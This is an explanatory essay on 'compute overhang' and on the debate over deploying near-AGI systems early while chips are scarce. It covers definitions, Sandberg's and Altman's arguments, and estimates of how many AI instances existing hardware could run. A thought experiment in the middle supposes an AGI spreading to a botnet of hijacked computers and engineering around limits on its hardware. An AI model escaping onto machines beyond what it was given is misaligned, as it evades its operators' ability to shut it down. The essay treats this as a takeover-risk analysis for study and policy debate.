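# Deploying near-AGI systems early, while computing hardware is scarce: the argument for and against

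## What a compute overhang is

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do all the cognitive work of a skilled human. A near-AGI system can do most but not all of that work. People who study the risks of such systems disagree about when developers should first deploy them. Some think early deployment is safer because, while chips are scarce and each copy is expensive, only a few copies can run, and people have time to see how they behave and correct what goes wrong. After some more years of chip building, millions of copies of the same software could start running almost at once. Critics answer that early deployment speeds up the building of both chips and AI, that the first few copies may teach people little, and that a delay need not end in a sudden jump in the number of copies.

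Both camps call that flood a "compute overhang", or, in the older form, a "hardware overhang". Compute is short for computing power, which people count in arithmetic operations, chips or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The phrase has at least four meanings, each referring to a different quantity.

### Training, inference and running instances

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that produces this file. The developer does it and pays for it once per model, usually using very many accelerators (chips built for AI work, such as data-centre GPUs) working together. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, which takes in a task and produces an answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. Every use of the model requires more inference, which someone has to pay for.

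A running instance is one copy of a model working on its own task, with its own working memory of the instructions, the documents and the work so far. Instances differ in this memory but have the same weights. So a developer who wants another instance needs only more chips to load the weights onto, not a second training run. A firm that wants another experienced engineer, by contrast, has to find a person with twenty years of schooling and practice.

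Running another instance of a model often doesn't require another chip, because one accelerator can serve several instances at the same time. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), by a writer who posts as devrandom, gives a figure of about 2,000 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion weights running on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, one chip can run 50 instances if each needs 40 tokens per second to work at a useful pace.

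As devrandom also points out, identical weights mean that when a developer improves the model with a little extra training, every instance can receive the improvement at once. Some readers of the post doubted that this is always an advantage, since a million identical workers might share the same blind spots, and models with different specialisms could not share improvements as freely.

### The definition of AI Impacts

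The definition most relevant to early deployment comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts. There is an overhang when "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time developers finish the software for such systems. Until then, the chips are used for other work. Once the software exists, their owners can switch them to running it, so there will probably be a great many powerful systems as soon as there is one. The entry adds that this might amplify the impact of human-level AI.

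AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which developers finish the software while the hardware to run it still costs a lot. The first powerful AI would then be very expensive, so it would stay rare.

The period of scarcity runs from the first near-AGI system until one instance costs less per hour than the human labour it replaces. Until then, employers have little reason to pay for an instance unless it is faster than a person or people who can do the task are hard to find. After that, every buyer of that kind of labour has a reason to want more instances, and the amount of hardware limits how many can run.

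### Other uses of the word

AI Impacts published a different definition five years after its first. *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission, mainly by spending more compute on training. This is a training overhang, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. Suppose a law caps the size of training runs for three years while chips get cheaper and budgets grow. When the cap ends, developers can jump to a much larger run than their last, and the size of that possible jump is the training overhang.

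An overhang can arise without a law. In an early version of the idea, Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), the overhang would come from a failure to notice what was possible. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, had cost an estimated $5 million in compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Any of them could have put $1 billion into a system a hundred times larger as soon as its executives believed in scaling up. Jones treated the number of copies anyone could run afterwards as a side issue, and mentioned running costs only to say that they would probably not be an obstacle.

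Other writers use "compute overhang" to mean room for better algorithms on the same chips. *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a situation in which new algorithms get far more out of existing computing power than the old ones did. Its example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

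Chess is a more vivid example. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports that Stockfish, a modern chess program, reaches the same playing strength on a 100 MHz personal-computer processor from 1994. Chips that could run a champion-level program were therefore on sale three years before Deep Blue won, but nobody had written the program. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimates the overhang in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

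The last use concerns the gap between the compute that trains a model and the compute that runs it. A reader who commented on *Cruxes for overhang* thought that this was what much of the talk about overhang was really about, and guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs, while about 8 were enough to run it. The commenter also expected the gap to widen, for a reason that takes two lines of arithmetic:

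- compute for training grows with (size of the model) × (amount of training data);
- compute for running, per token, grows with the size of the model alone.

Training a model three times larger on three times as much data takes nine times as much compute, while running it takes three times as much, so the ratio of training compute to running compute triples. A reader of devrandom's post observed that if the amount of data stayed the same, both would triple and the ratio would not change. However, developers generally use more data for larger models.

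This gap is one way an overhang in the 2018 sense can arise, because a training run's chips are free once it ends. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the companion website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how, if building the system took more hardware than running it does, the hardware that built it can then run large numbers of fast copies. The same possibility is the basis of devrandom's post, which gives an estimate of about a million instances on a single training cluster.

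### How people talk past each other

Someone who says that pausing large training runs would create an overhang is talking about training overhang. This doesn't conflict with the reply that an overhang already exists because finished models take so little compute to run, which is about the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it.

*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a 2023 LessWrong post, proposed that people drop the phrase or define it every time they use it. The author had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered this concept useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train such a system, so a claim about hardware means something only relative to a given level of algorithms. If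 the field had to settle on one meaning, the author suggested using the term for how easily developers could scale up the largest training runs.

Commenters also disagreed about what the term meant. One objected that the proposed definition had little to do with how the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the phrase in his book *Superintelligence*, where he was discussing how fast AI would advance after reaching human level. The same commenter suggested splitting the term in two. A pre-AGI overhang would exist if somebody could find an algorithm that leads to AGI before developers have scaled training runs as far as they can. A post-AGI overhang would be the gap between the compute that built the first AGI and the more efficient designs that AI-aided research could soon discover. When another participant asked what exactly that gap lay between, the commenter redefined it as a gap in intelligence,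 not compute, meaning how much more capability a later design could get from the compute that built the first AGI. Someone else listed seven things they used the word for, including the chance that a small group far from the leading companies makes a breakthrough and the likelihood that controls on compute would change the course of AI.

devrandom, writing a year later, knew of the dispute and went back to the 2018 definition as the one closest to the original use. It is also the one that fits the case for early deployment, which turns on how many copies of a new system can run on the day it exists.

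### Counting instances

That number is a ratio:

**instances = accelerators available / accelerators needed per instance**

If a new system needs 1,000 accelerators per instance, a hypothetical fleet of 1 million accelerators can run 1,000 instances, about the staff of a mid-sized company. If the system needs only 8 per instance, the same fleet can run 125,000 instances, about the working population of a fair-sized city, without any new chips. If 50 instances can share one accelerator, the fleet can run 50 million.

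Neither number in the ratio is fixed. The numerator depends on whose accelerators count as available and how many of them their owners would take away from other work. The denominator depends on the size of the model, the efficiency of the software, and how much compute developers choose to use each time they run the model. Using more compute per run, which is called inference scaling, can get better results from a finished model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. The owner of a fleet can therefore run one model either as many ordinary instances or as fewer, stronger ones.

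The four senses of "overhang" can also give such different figures for the invented fleet that people could reasonably disagree about whether its overhang is modest or huge. Suppose the developer trained the 1,000-chip system on 50,000 accelerators. In the 2018 sense, the overhang is the 1,000 instances that the whole fleet can run. One way to express the gap between training and running is the 50 instances that the training cluster alone can run once it is free. The training overhang is a factor of 20, because the fleet is 20 times the size of the cluster used for the last training run. If a better algorithm then cuts the number of chips needed from 1,000 to 8, the algorithmic overhang turns out to have been a factor of 125.

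The ratio gives only the number of copies, not how much they could achieve together. While devrandom thought a million instances might amount to a collective superintelligence, one of the post's readers expected them to resemble a large human organisation, which gets far more work done than one person but isn't much cleverer.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff is slow if it takes years, and fast if it takes weeks or months. Older texts use another scale. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the fourth chapter of Bostrom's book, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow to most people who write about it now. The starting point has also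 changed. Bostrom counts from when AI reaches human level, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, counts from an earlier point.

Bostrom's model of the process is a single equation:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Hardware affects both. Bostrom suggests that hardware recalcitrance may be low, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. If instances of the system can do AI research, running more of them also adds effort to the next improvement. In a compute overhang the chips already exist, so a project can buy hardware and run more instances without waiting for factories to make more chips.

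### Building, internal use and release

"Deployment" can blur the differences between building a system, using it internally and releasing it, which a developer does at different times and sometimes not at all. Building ends with a finished and tested set of weights, when hardly any instances need to be running. In internal use, the developer runs instances inside its own company, for example to write code or do AI research, and outsiders may not know how many there are or what they are doing. Release gives customers access, usually to instances running on hardware that the developer owns or rents. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the system.

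A policy can stop one of these without stopping the others. *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a developer who stops deploying but keeps training can still learn how to make more powerful models, to the extent that the learning comes from training. AI Impacts also ties different benefits to different steps. Safety research could largely go ahead without wide release, provided developers share their models with safety researchers. Society's preparation for stronger systems seems to depend mostly on release, though alarming demonstrations could prompt some of it.

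Early deployment means using a near-AGI system as soon as developers can build it, instead of waiting for better safety methods while hardware accumulates. This includes both internal use and release. For example, a company that runs ten thousand instances on its own research has deployed early even if it doesn't sell access to any of them.

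## The case for deploying early, premise by premise

The case for early deployment grew out of a forecast that several AI researchers had been making since the 1980s. They argued that hardware would improve until the processing power of a human brain was cheap, that programmers would probably work out the software within two decades of that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, and Anders Sandberg worked at Oxford.

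The weakest step was from cheap hardware to working software. In a blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machines had not become more intelligent at anything like that rate. Progress may depend on rare ideas that come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for a year will probably not get as far as 1,000 people working for ten.

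How human-level AI arrives then depends on what held it up:

1. An AI system can do more when it has more hardware. It can run faster, think better or work as more copies, and all of these speed up further progress in AI.
2. Suppose hardware is the limit. Researchers will then build the first human-level AI as soon as the biggest computer they can afford is big enough. That one system takes up nearly the whole machine, which leaves little for extra copies, and further growth has to wait for more hardware.
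3. Suppose software is the limit. Chips pass the level of the human brain and keep improving for years while programmers search for the missing ideas. Once they find them, they can run many copies, or much faster ones, straight away.
4. So AI that arrives early should grow at first at about the pace of Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years), and AI that arrives late should take off sharply.

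Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for AI that arrives late but smoothly. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, stressed the speed of the first systems more than their number. She argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run them at far more than human speed.

The hardware-limited case is less reassuring than it looks, because growth can also come from better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI systems able to do all AI research could plausibly make progress faster and faster through software alone. If a round of such research halves the hardware that each instance needs, the same chips can run twice as many instances.

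### From forecast to advice

Sandberg worried that a sharp takeoff would find most societies unprepared, leave researchers little time to make the systems docile, and tempt everyone to compromise on safety for the advantage of getting there first. If software looked like the limiting factor, he thought it might be important to have institutions ready, including researchers who recognised the risk, incentives against arms races and perhaps even a deliberate slowing of Moore's law. He didn't expect much from this, because few people would pay to prepare for a breakthrough that almost nobody saw coming, and he doubted that anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

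The alternative was to speed up development. Removing the software limits on AI was presumably very hard, or somebody would have done it already. But people could speed up brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer, by working harder on scanning technology and the relevant neuroscience. With luck, emulations would then arrive while hardware was still the limit. Sandberg admitted that the neuroscience might instead hold up emulation, and spare hardware would then accumulate just as it would for AI. Emulations might also give researchers the missing insights for AI, which he considered a relatively good outcome because the AI would at least come early.

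By this point the forecast had turned into advice to bring a dangerous technology forward so that it arrives before the hardware to run it is plentiful. That is a bigger step than it seems, because Shulman and Sandberg were comparing two worlds that differ in how hard the software is to write, which nobody can choose. Waiting, by contrast, is a deliberate choice to hold the software back, and it produces an overhang only if people keep building chips in the meantime.

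### OpenAI's version

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar argument in January 2023. When the journalist Connie Loizos asked him how far away AGI was, he described a two-by-two matrix in which timelines (the time until AGI) are short or long and takeoff is slow or fast. He said the safest world, and the one he most hoped for, had a short timeline and a slow takeoff (*Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, 2023).

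Altman gave his reasons a month later in a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a statement on OpenAI's website. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought that short timelines made it easier for developers to coordinate, and also made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people time to adapt and to work out by experiment how to make AI safe. The main text also makes a broader argument, unrelated to chips, that people learn more from using a series of gradually stronger systems than from planning for one sudden arrival. Altman added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

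Altman later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI had optimised itself for a world of short timelines and slow takeoff, and that a slow takeoff is hard to get if timelines are long (*What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*).

The clause about overhang puzzled some readers. Developers in 2023 still had plenty of room to enlarge their training runs, so an AGI built soon would arrive during a large overhang in the training sense of the word. Altman's claim makes more sense under the 2018 definition, which concerns running copies of a trained system. If everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years while chips kept improving, the system they eventually built might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

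Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, guessed at a different mechanism. Suppose people can cope with an AI of IQ 200 but not one of IQ 1000. They then want as much time as possible between the two, because the weaker system is strong enough to be worth studying and may even help with the research. If developers do a lot of AI research now, they will find most of the easy algorithmic improvements, and further progress will depend on compute, which grows slowly and visibly. If they do little, an AI of IQ 200 could find those improvements itself and reach IQ 1000 before anyone noticed. Because this jump would come from better algorithms, the argument could hold even if the number of chips never changed.

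Alexander was not convinced, and argued that a company that really wanted gradual adaptation would release a system, wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI, however, released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. The plan also depends on companies that hurried at first becoming careful once the stakes rise.

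### A reconstruction from outside

That same year, two writers with no connection to OpenAI published the fullest defence of the position. They wanted to state it well enough that Altman would recognise it as his own view, though neither fully accepted it.

They conceded that if a slow takeoff were possible at any time, a long timeline would be better than a short one, because it would give people just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. So the argument only works if a slow takeoff is more likely when AGI comes soon, and they had two main reasons to think so. The first was that coordination seemed easier in 2023, when there were only a handful of leading developers, all of them Western, and most at least acknowledged the dangers. Anyone building AGI also needed so much compute that others would notice. All of this could change as more companies caught up. The second reason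 was that the overhang was plausibly smaller than it would be later. A new computing technology, a sudden rush of investment or the end of a ban on large training runs could make the supply of compute jump.

They also argued that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, which makes a shorter timeline worth accepting. They concluded that it might be safest for the leading company to use up the available overhang now, even though this brings AGI closer, so that less is left for a sudden jump later.

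A commenter replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The point is fair, but the argument only requires that developers can make a slow takeoff more likely. The real disagreement is about how much more likely they can make it. The two writers listed that among their open questions, along with how hard it is to make AI safe and whether anyone can slow AI down without adding to the overhang.

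### What OpenAI has kept and what it has left out

OpenAI still had the 2023 statement on its website in June 2026. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* includes a notice from October 2025, whose only warning is that the information about the company's structure is out of date. OpenAI has therefore not publicly withdrawn the claim about short timelines, but it has since defended early deployment mostly on other grounds.

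OpenAI was still arguing for learning from use in early 2025. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and argued that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, objected in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that the word "continuous" leaves readers guessing how fast OpenAI expects AGI to come. A takeoff can be continuous, with no sudden jumps, and still be very fast.

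OpenAI now considers its decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 too cautious. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, replied that the staged release of GPT-2 was itself gradual deployment. Fortune (2025) reported his fear that the new approach tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Anyone who believes that waiting builds up an overhang has a reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to delay a release, since on that view delay is also dangerous.

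The part about hardware, by contrast, is missing from two of the company's main later texts. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) contains nothing about overhang or the safety of short timelines, though it raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study systems that are close to improving themselves. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI. He expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until developers share safety standards. If the 2023 argument is right, a slowdown has a drawback, because chips accumulate while it lasts, but Pachocki doesn't discuss this.

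Altman may also have lost some confidence in the slow takeoff he preferred. In a February 2026 interview in India, he said he expected a faster takeoff than he had originally thought, if VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports him correctly. OpenAI's most recent evidence for learning by deployment comes from a setting where chip scarcity played no obvious part. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff with limited access to a model for very long tasks saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It could have kept this trial small even if chips had been cheap, because it controlled who used the model.

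### The six premises

Altman's footnote is about when AGI should arrive. To get from there to the claim that developers should put a near-AGI system to use as soon as they can build one, a defender needs six premises:

1. When developers can first build a near-AGI system, the existing hardware can run only a few instances of it.
2. Each instance stays expensive, compared with the human labour it replaces, for long enough to matter.
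3. People can control a few expensive instances more easily than a great many cheap ones.
4. Deploying the system does not itself end the scarcity.
5. If developers waited, hardware would keep accumulating, and a later deployment would start with an overhang.
6. The time people gain with deployed systems is worth more than the time they give up before deployment.

If each of the six premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 26 per cent. But they aren't independent, since a sudden fall in the price of chips would threaten both of the first two. And when one premise fails, the others often still support a weaker conclusion.

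If the hardware can run millions of copies from the first day, there is no scarcity to take advantage of. A defender of early deployment can still argue that waiting would make the number even larger. That is a reason to prefer ten million copies to a hundred million, but it gives us little reason to expect that people could supervise either number.

A period of scarcity might also last only a few months. OpenAI estimated in late 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI capability had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, an instance that costs $1,000 an hour would cost $25 an hour a year later. Developers could still use a few months for intensive testing, but governments could hardly write and pass a law in that time. Anyone who wanted scarcity to last longer would have to impose it, for instance with a legal limit on the number of instances.

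If instead scarcity lasts but doesn't make the systems easier to control, perhaps because a single instance can do serious damage, the safety argument loses its main premise. An economic argument remains, because a few expensive instances can replace only a few workers, which gives everyone else some time to adjust.

The premises about deployment and waiting are easier to judge with numbers. Take an invented system of which the existing hardware can run 1,000 instances on the day developers can first build it, and leave out any improvement in software:

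| What happens | Instances on the first day of deployment | Instances five years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Developers deploy now, and hardware doubles every year | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Developers wait five years, and hardware doubles every year | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Developers deploy now, and their earnings pay for so many chips that hardware doubles every six months | 1,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Developers wait five years, and weaker demand means that hardware doubles only every 30 months | 4,000 | 4,000 |

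If hardware doubles every year whatever developers do, early deployment doesn't reduce the number of instances running in the fifth year, which is 32,000 either way. Its only benefit is that the number grows through 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 first, giving people a chance to correct mistakes at each stage.

If deployment pays for faster chip building, the number of instances reaches 32,000 after two and a half years and more than a million after five. This is why critics paid attention when Altman later tried to raise money for making more AI chips. A defender could argue more narrowly that developers should build the system early but run it only for study, without selling it. Even that argument fails if the developer uses the instances to speed up its own AI research and chip design.

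If chip building slows down while developers wait, the later deployment starts with 4,000 instances, which is more than 1,000 but still not a huge number. Hardware then doesn't make waiting dangerous, and the case for early deployment has to rest on what people can learn from using the system. The same would be true if governments held back chip production. Some people expect that to be easier than holding back software, because chip making depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. This option, which Sandberg had already mentioned in 2010, would avoid an overhang without bringing AGI closer.

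Finally, even if all the premises about hardware are true, waiting could still be safer if five years of safety research without a deployed near-AGI system are worth more than five years with a few thousand instances at work. In that case, the argument would only support making the scarcity last as long as possible once somebody has deployed such a system for other reasons, and would give no reason to deploy early.

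### An AGI in 1999

A thought experiment from an online discussion of AI risk illustrates the hardware argument. Suppose an AGI could have been built in 1999 or 2009, but could run only on a specialised, expensive supercomputer, of which only one or two existed. Suppose also that it could not spread to a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), or that doing so would have made it less than twice as capable. Would the world have been safer in that case than if the first AGI arrives in 2029, when anywhere from a few dozen to several billion existing computers could run it?

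The person who asked the question answered "maybe". In 1999 there would be at most two instances. If one behaved badly, its operators could shut down half of the world's AGI by switching off one machine, and nobody could get to four instances without building two more supercomputers. In 2029, in the worst case, there could be billions of instances before anyone had seen how the first one behaved. But the answer depends on how long the number of instances stays small. If it takes years or decades to build more such supercomputers, or to adapt the program to ordinary ones, people can experiment in relative safety. If it takes months, the same person expected the world to end anyway, but earlier, in about 2000 or 2010.

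Running only a few instances also makes rare faults harder to notice. If a dangerous fault shows up on average once in every 1,000 days that an instance runs, operators with two instances would wait about 500 days to see it. They would be safer than operators with a billion instances, who would see it a million times a day, but after a first year without seeing it they might decide that the system was fine.

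The argument depends most on the assumption that the AGI cannot spread to ordinary computers, even though software can be copied. If the supercomputer has 10,000 processors no faster than a home computer's, then 100 million home computers on the internet have the raw computing power of 10,000 such supercomputers. The main obstacle to running the AGI on them is the slow connections between them, and an AGI might be good at engineering ways around that. Without this assumption, 1999 also has an overhang, and deploying early no longer guarantees that there will be only two instances.

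The thought experiment also assumes that AGI will always need a supercomputer. Chess at Deep Blue's level once required one, but better programs later made it possible on a home computer. Similarly, the first AGI program might need a supercomputer only because it is the first, and better programs could then end the scarcity without any new hardware.

The comparison also leaves out any benefit from the twenty or thirty extra years. By 2029 researchers might understand such systems far better than they did in 1999, or they might have learned very little without one to study. A defender of early deployment has to believe something close to the second possibility.

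The supercomputer is the least realistic part of the argument when it is applied to near-AGI systems today. Developers train and run their models on the same kinds of accelerators that data centres around the world already use by the million. A new system would probably run on those too, so how scarce it is at first depends on how many accelerators each instance needs.

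## How many instances the existing hardware can run

The first premise is that the chips that exist when developers first build a near-AGI system can run only a few instances of it. Current models are some evidence against this, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it.

### From one training run to many copies

Meta trained Llama 3, a family of language models released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. A single instance writing 40 tokens a second would need almost 12,000 years to produce that much. A training run processes it in weeks or months because the text already exists, so thousands of chips can work on different passages at the same time. A running instance can't divide its work this way, since each new token depends on the ones before it. It therefore occupies only a small part of the cluster, and the rest can run other instances.

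A rule of thumb shows how many. To produce one token, a model does about two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every weight. If the chips are equally efficient at both jobs, the cluster that trained a model can run:

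**instances = 3 × training tokens / (seconds of training × tokens per second per instance)**

The number of instances doesn't depend on the size of the model. Hardware that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days can run about 130,000 instances of it at 40 tokens a second each.

A reply on the AI Impacts blog points out that a single training run could produce a level of capability nobody had before, and anyone with the weights could then run many copies of the model.

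### The estimate of 1.2 million

The figure of about a million instances in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* comes from a more direct calculation:

1. Meta trained the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s.
2. One H100 can run that model at about 2,000 tokens per second, so the cluster can produce 24,000 × 2,000 = 48 million tokens per second.
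3. An instance needs 40 tokens per second to work at a useful pace.
4. The cluster can therefore run 48 million / 40 = 1.2 million instances.

This is about nine times the 130,000 above, and the difference comes from the length of the training run. Putting 1.2 million instances into the formula gives a training time of only eleven days. Meta had not built so large a cluster for a model that small, and devrandom mentions in a footnote that a model with 400 billion parameters was still in training. If the larger model runs at 70/400 of the speed, the same cluster can run about 210,000 instances of it on the day training ends, which is still a workforce the size of a very large company's.

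The assumption that the ratio between training and running will be the same for an AGI is more doubtful. devrandom defends it by comparing Llama 3 with a child. Twenty years is about 600 million seconds, so if the senses take in 10 million bits per second, a person receives about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 20. Llama 3's training text comes to about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. devrandom calls these amounts comparable, although the child's is some 25 times larger. But this gap isn't a reason to expect few instances. If an AGI needed 25 times as much data, training a model of the same size in the same time would take a cluster 25 times more powerful, which could then run 25 times as many copies.

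devrandom gives two reasons the estimate could also be too high. A new method might train an AGI on a much smaller cluster, which would leave less hardware free afterwards. Or developers might reach AGI early by combining many weaker models into one system, so that each instance needs far more hardware. devrandom would welcome the second outcome because it would reduce the overhang when AGI arrives.

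### The memory objection

The strongest objection to the estimate came from a reader who thought devrandom should have counted memory instead of arithmetic, because memory usually limits inference, even though arithmetic limits training.

A chip that runs a model has to hold the shared weights and each instance's working memory, called the key-value cache. This cache stores intermediate results for every token the instance has read or written, so it grows with the length of the task. Instances working on different tasks can share little of this cache.

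Inference is efficient when many instances share the same weights. For every new token, the chip has to read the weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for one instance. Operators therefore run many instances in parallel and use each reading of the weights for all of them. According to the objector, an H100 can do up to about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, so it needs roughly 1,000 parallel instances to keep its arithmetic units busy. If the weights take up one terabyte and each instance's working memory takes up another, those 1,000 instances need 1,001 terabytes, so the chips run out of memory long before their arithmetic units are fully used.

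The objector's main example is a model the size of a human brain, with 100 trillion parameters, in which each instance's working memory takes up 1 per cent as much space as the weights:

- at one byte per parameter, the weights take up 100 terabytes;
- 1 per cent of that is 1 terabyte of working memory per instance;
- a million instances need a million terabytes;
- an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so they need about 12.5 million H100s.

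The objector rounded this to 10 million. devrandom's figure was 24,000 chips for 1.2 million instances, while this example needs more than 500 times as many chips for slightly fewer instances.

Someone else replied that the problem was much smaller in practice. A well-optimised system generates tokens perhaps 3 to 10 times more slowly than it reads them. Prices were consistent with this, as OpenAI and Anthropic charged about three to five times as much for an output token as for an input token. A model can read a text in parallel but has to write one token at a time, so a severe memory shortage should have made the gap much wider. They doubted that larger models would make much difference.

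The objector answered that prices reflect what customers happen to ask for, and most requests at the time were short questions that used hardly any working memory. If every request instead filled the working memory, and this took up 10 per cent of the total, the objector calculated that the chips could use at most 1 per cent of their arithmetic capacity while writing. If they used 30 per cent while reading, output tokens should cost 30 times as much as input tokens.

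The objector has the stronger argument here. The first premise is about systems that can do most of a skilled person's work, which usually requires keeping track of a long task. The token prices of 2024 show only that short conversations need little memory. The objector estimated human thought at about 9 tokens per second, or roughly a million tokens in a working week, while GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models for programming at the time, could hold 128,000 tokens.

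The objection applies even to the model in the original estimate. Llama 3's published design implies that the 70-billion-parameter version needs about a third of a megabyte of working memory per token. An instance with 262,000 tokens of context would therefore need about 86 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold, so the figure of 50 instances per chip is realistic only for short tasks. Many newer models store their working memory much more compactly, though how much more varies by design.

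Chips have changed too. Li of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. An agent is one or more instances working through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The index behind the estimate, which *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes in Russian, measures how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in its working memory and adds about 1,000 more. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, though its advantage in arithmetic is much smaller. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300's throughput was about half what the index predicted.

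These results support the objector's view that arithmetic capacity alone is a poor guide to the number of instances. They also show that chip designers have been easing the memory shortage. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes, so the million brain-sized instances would need about 3.5 million GB300s instead of 12.5 million H100s. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* already takes memory into account by counting running research agents by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory.

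### "Counting AGIs"

*Counting AGIs*, a project written for a course on AI safety, estimates the number of instances more systematically, by dividing the compute that the first developer of AGI will have by the compute that one AGI needs. To estimate the developer's compute, it takes forecasts of the largest training runs and assumes that each run lasts 100 days and that the same chips are then available for inference.

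The second number depends on what counts as one AGI. Most of the estimates base this on how many words a person processes. If a person's reading, writing and inner speech add up to a certain number of tokens per second, a system that produces ten times as many counts as ten AGIs. The project uses four rates, from 1.16 tokens per second, the speed of human typing, to 13.33, a deliberately generous figure from Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. All four are well below devrandom's 40, so they give more instances from the same hardware.

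For an AGI that arrives around 2030, the results are far apart:

| Assumption about the cost of running an AGI | Number of AGIs |
|---|---|
| Same ratio of training compute to compute per token as GPT-3 | 8,000 to 90,000 |
| Same cost per token as GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |
| Same number of operations as a human brain, at 10¹⁵ per second | 22 million |
| 100 times as many parameters as GPT-4, on the chips expected in 2030 | 20 million to 225 million |

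The first row is low because it assumes that the compute needed per token grows in exact proportion to training compute. The project calls this its least appealing method. In practice, developers usually use part of any increase in training compute to train on more data, not all of it to train a larger model. The second row is high because it assumes that training compute grows about 9,000-fold while the compute needed per token stays the same. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose forecast the project discusses, had argued that better algorithms might roughly offset the extra compute that larger models need.

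All four rows assume that an AI needs as many tokens as a person to do the same work. The project therefore adds a correction for systems that need more. If an AGI needs 1,000 tokens where a person needs one, the estimate based on 2030 chips (at reading speed) falls from about 50 million to 50,000, and the estimate based on GPT-3's ratio falls to a few dozen or fewer.

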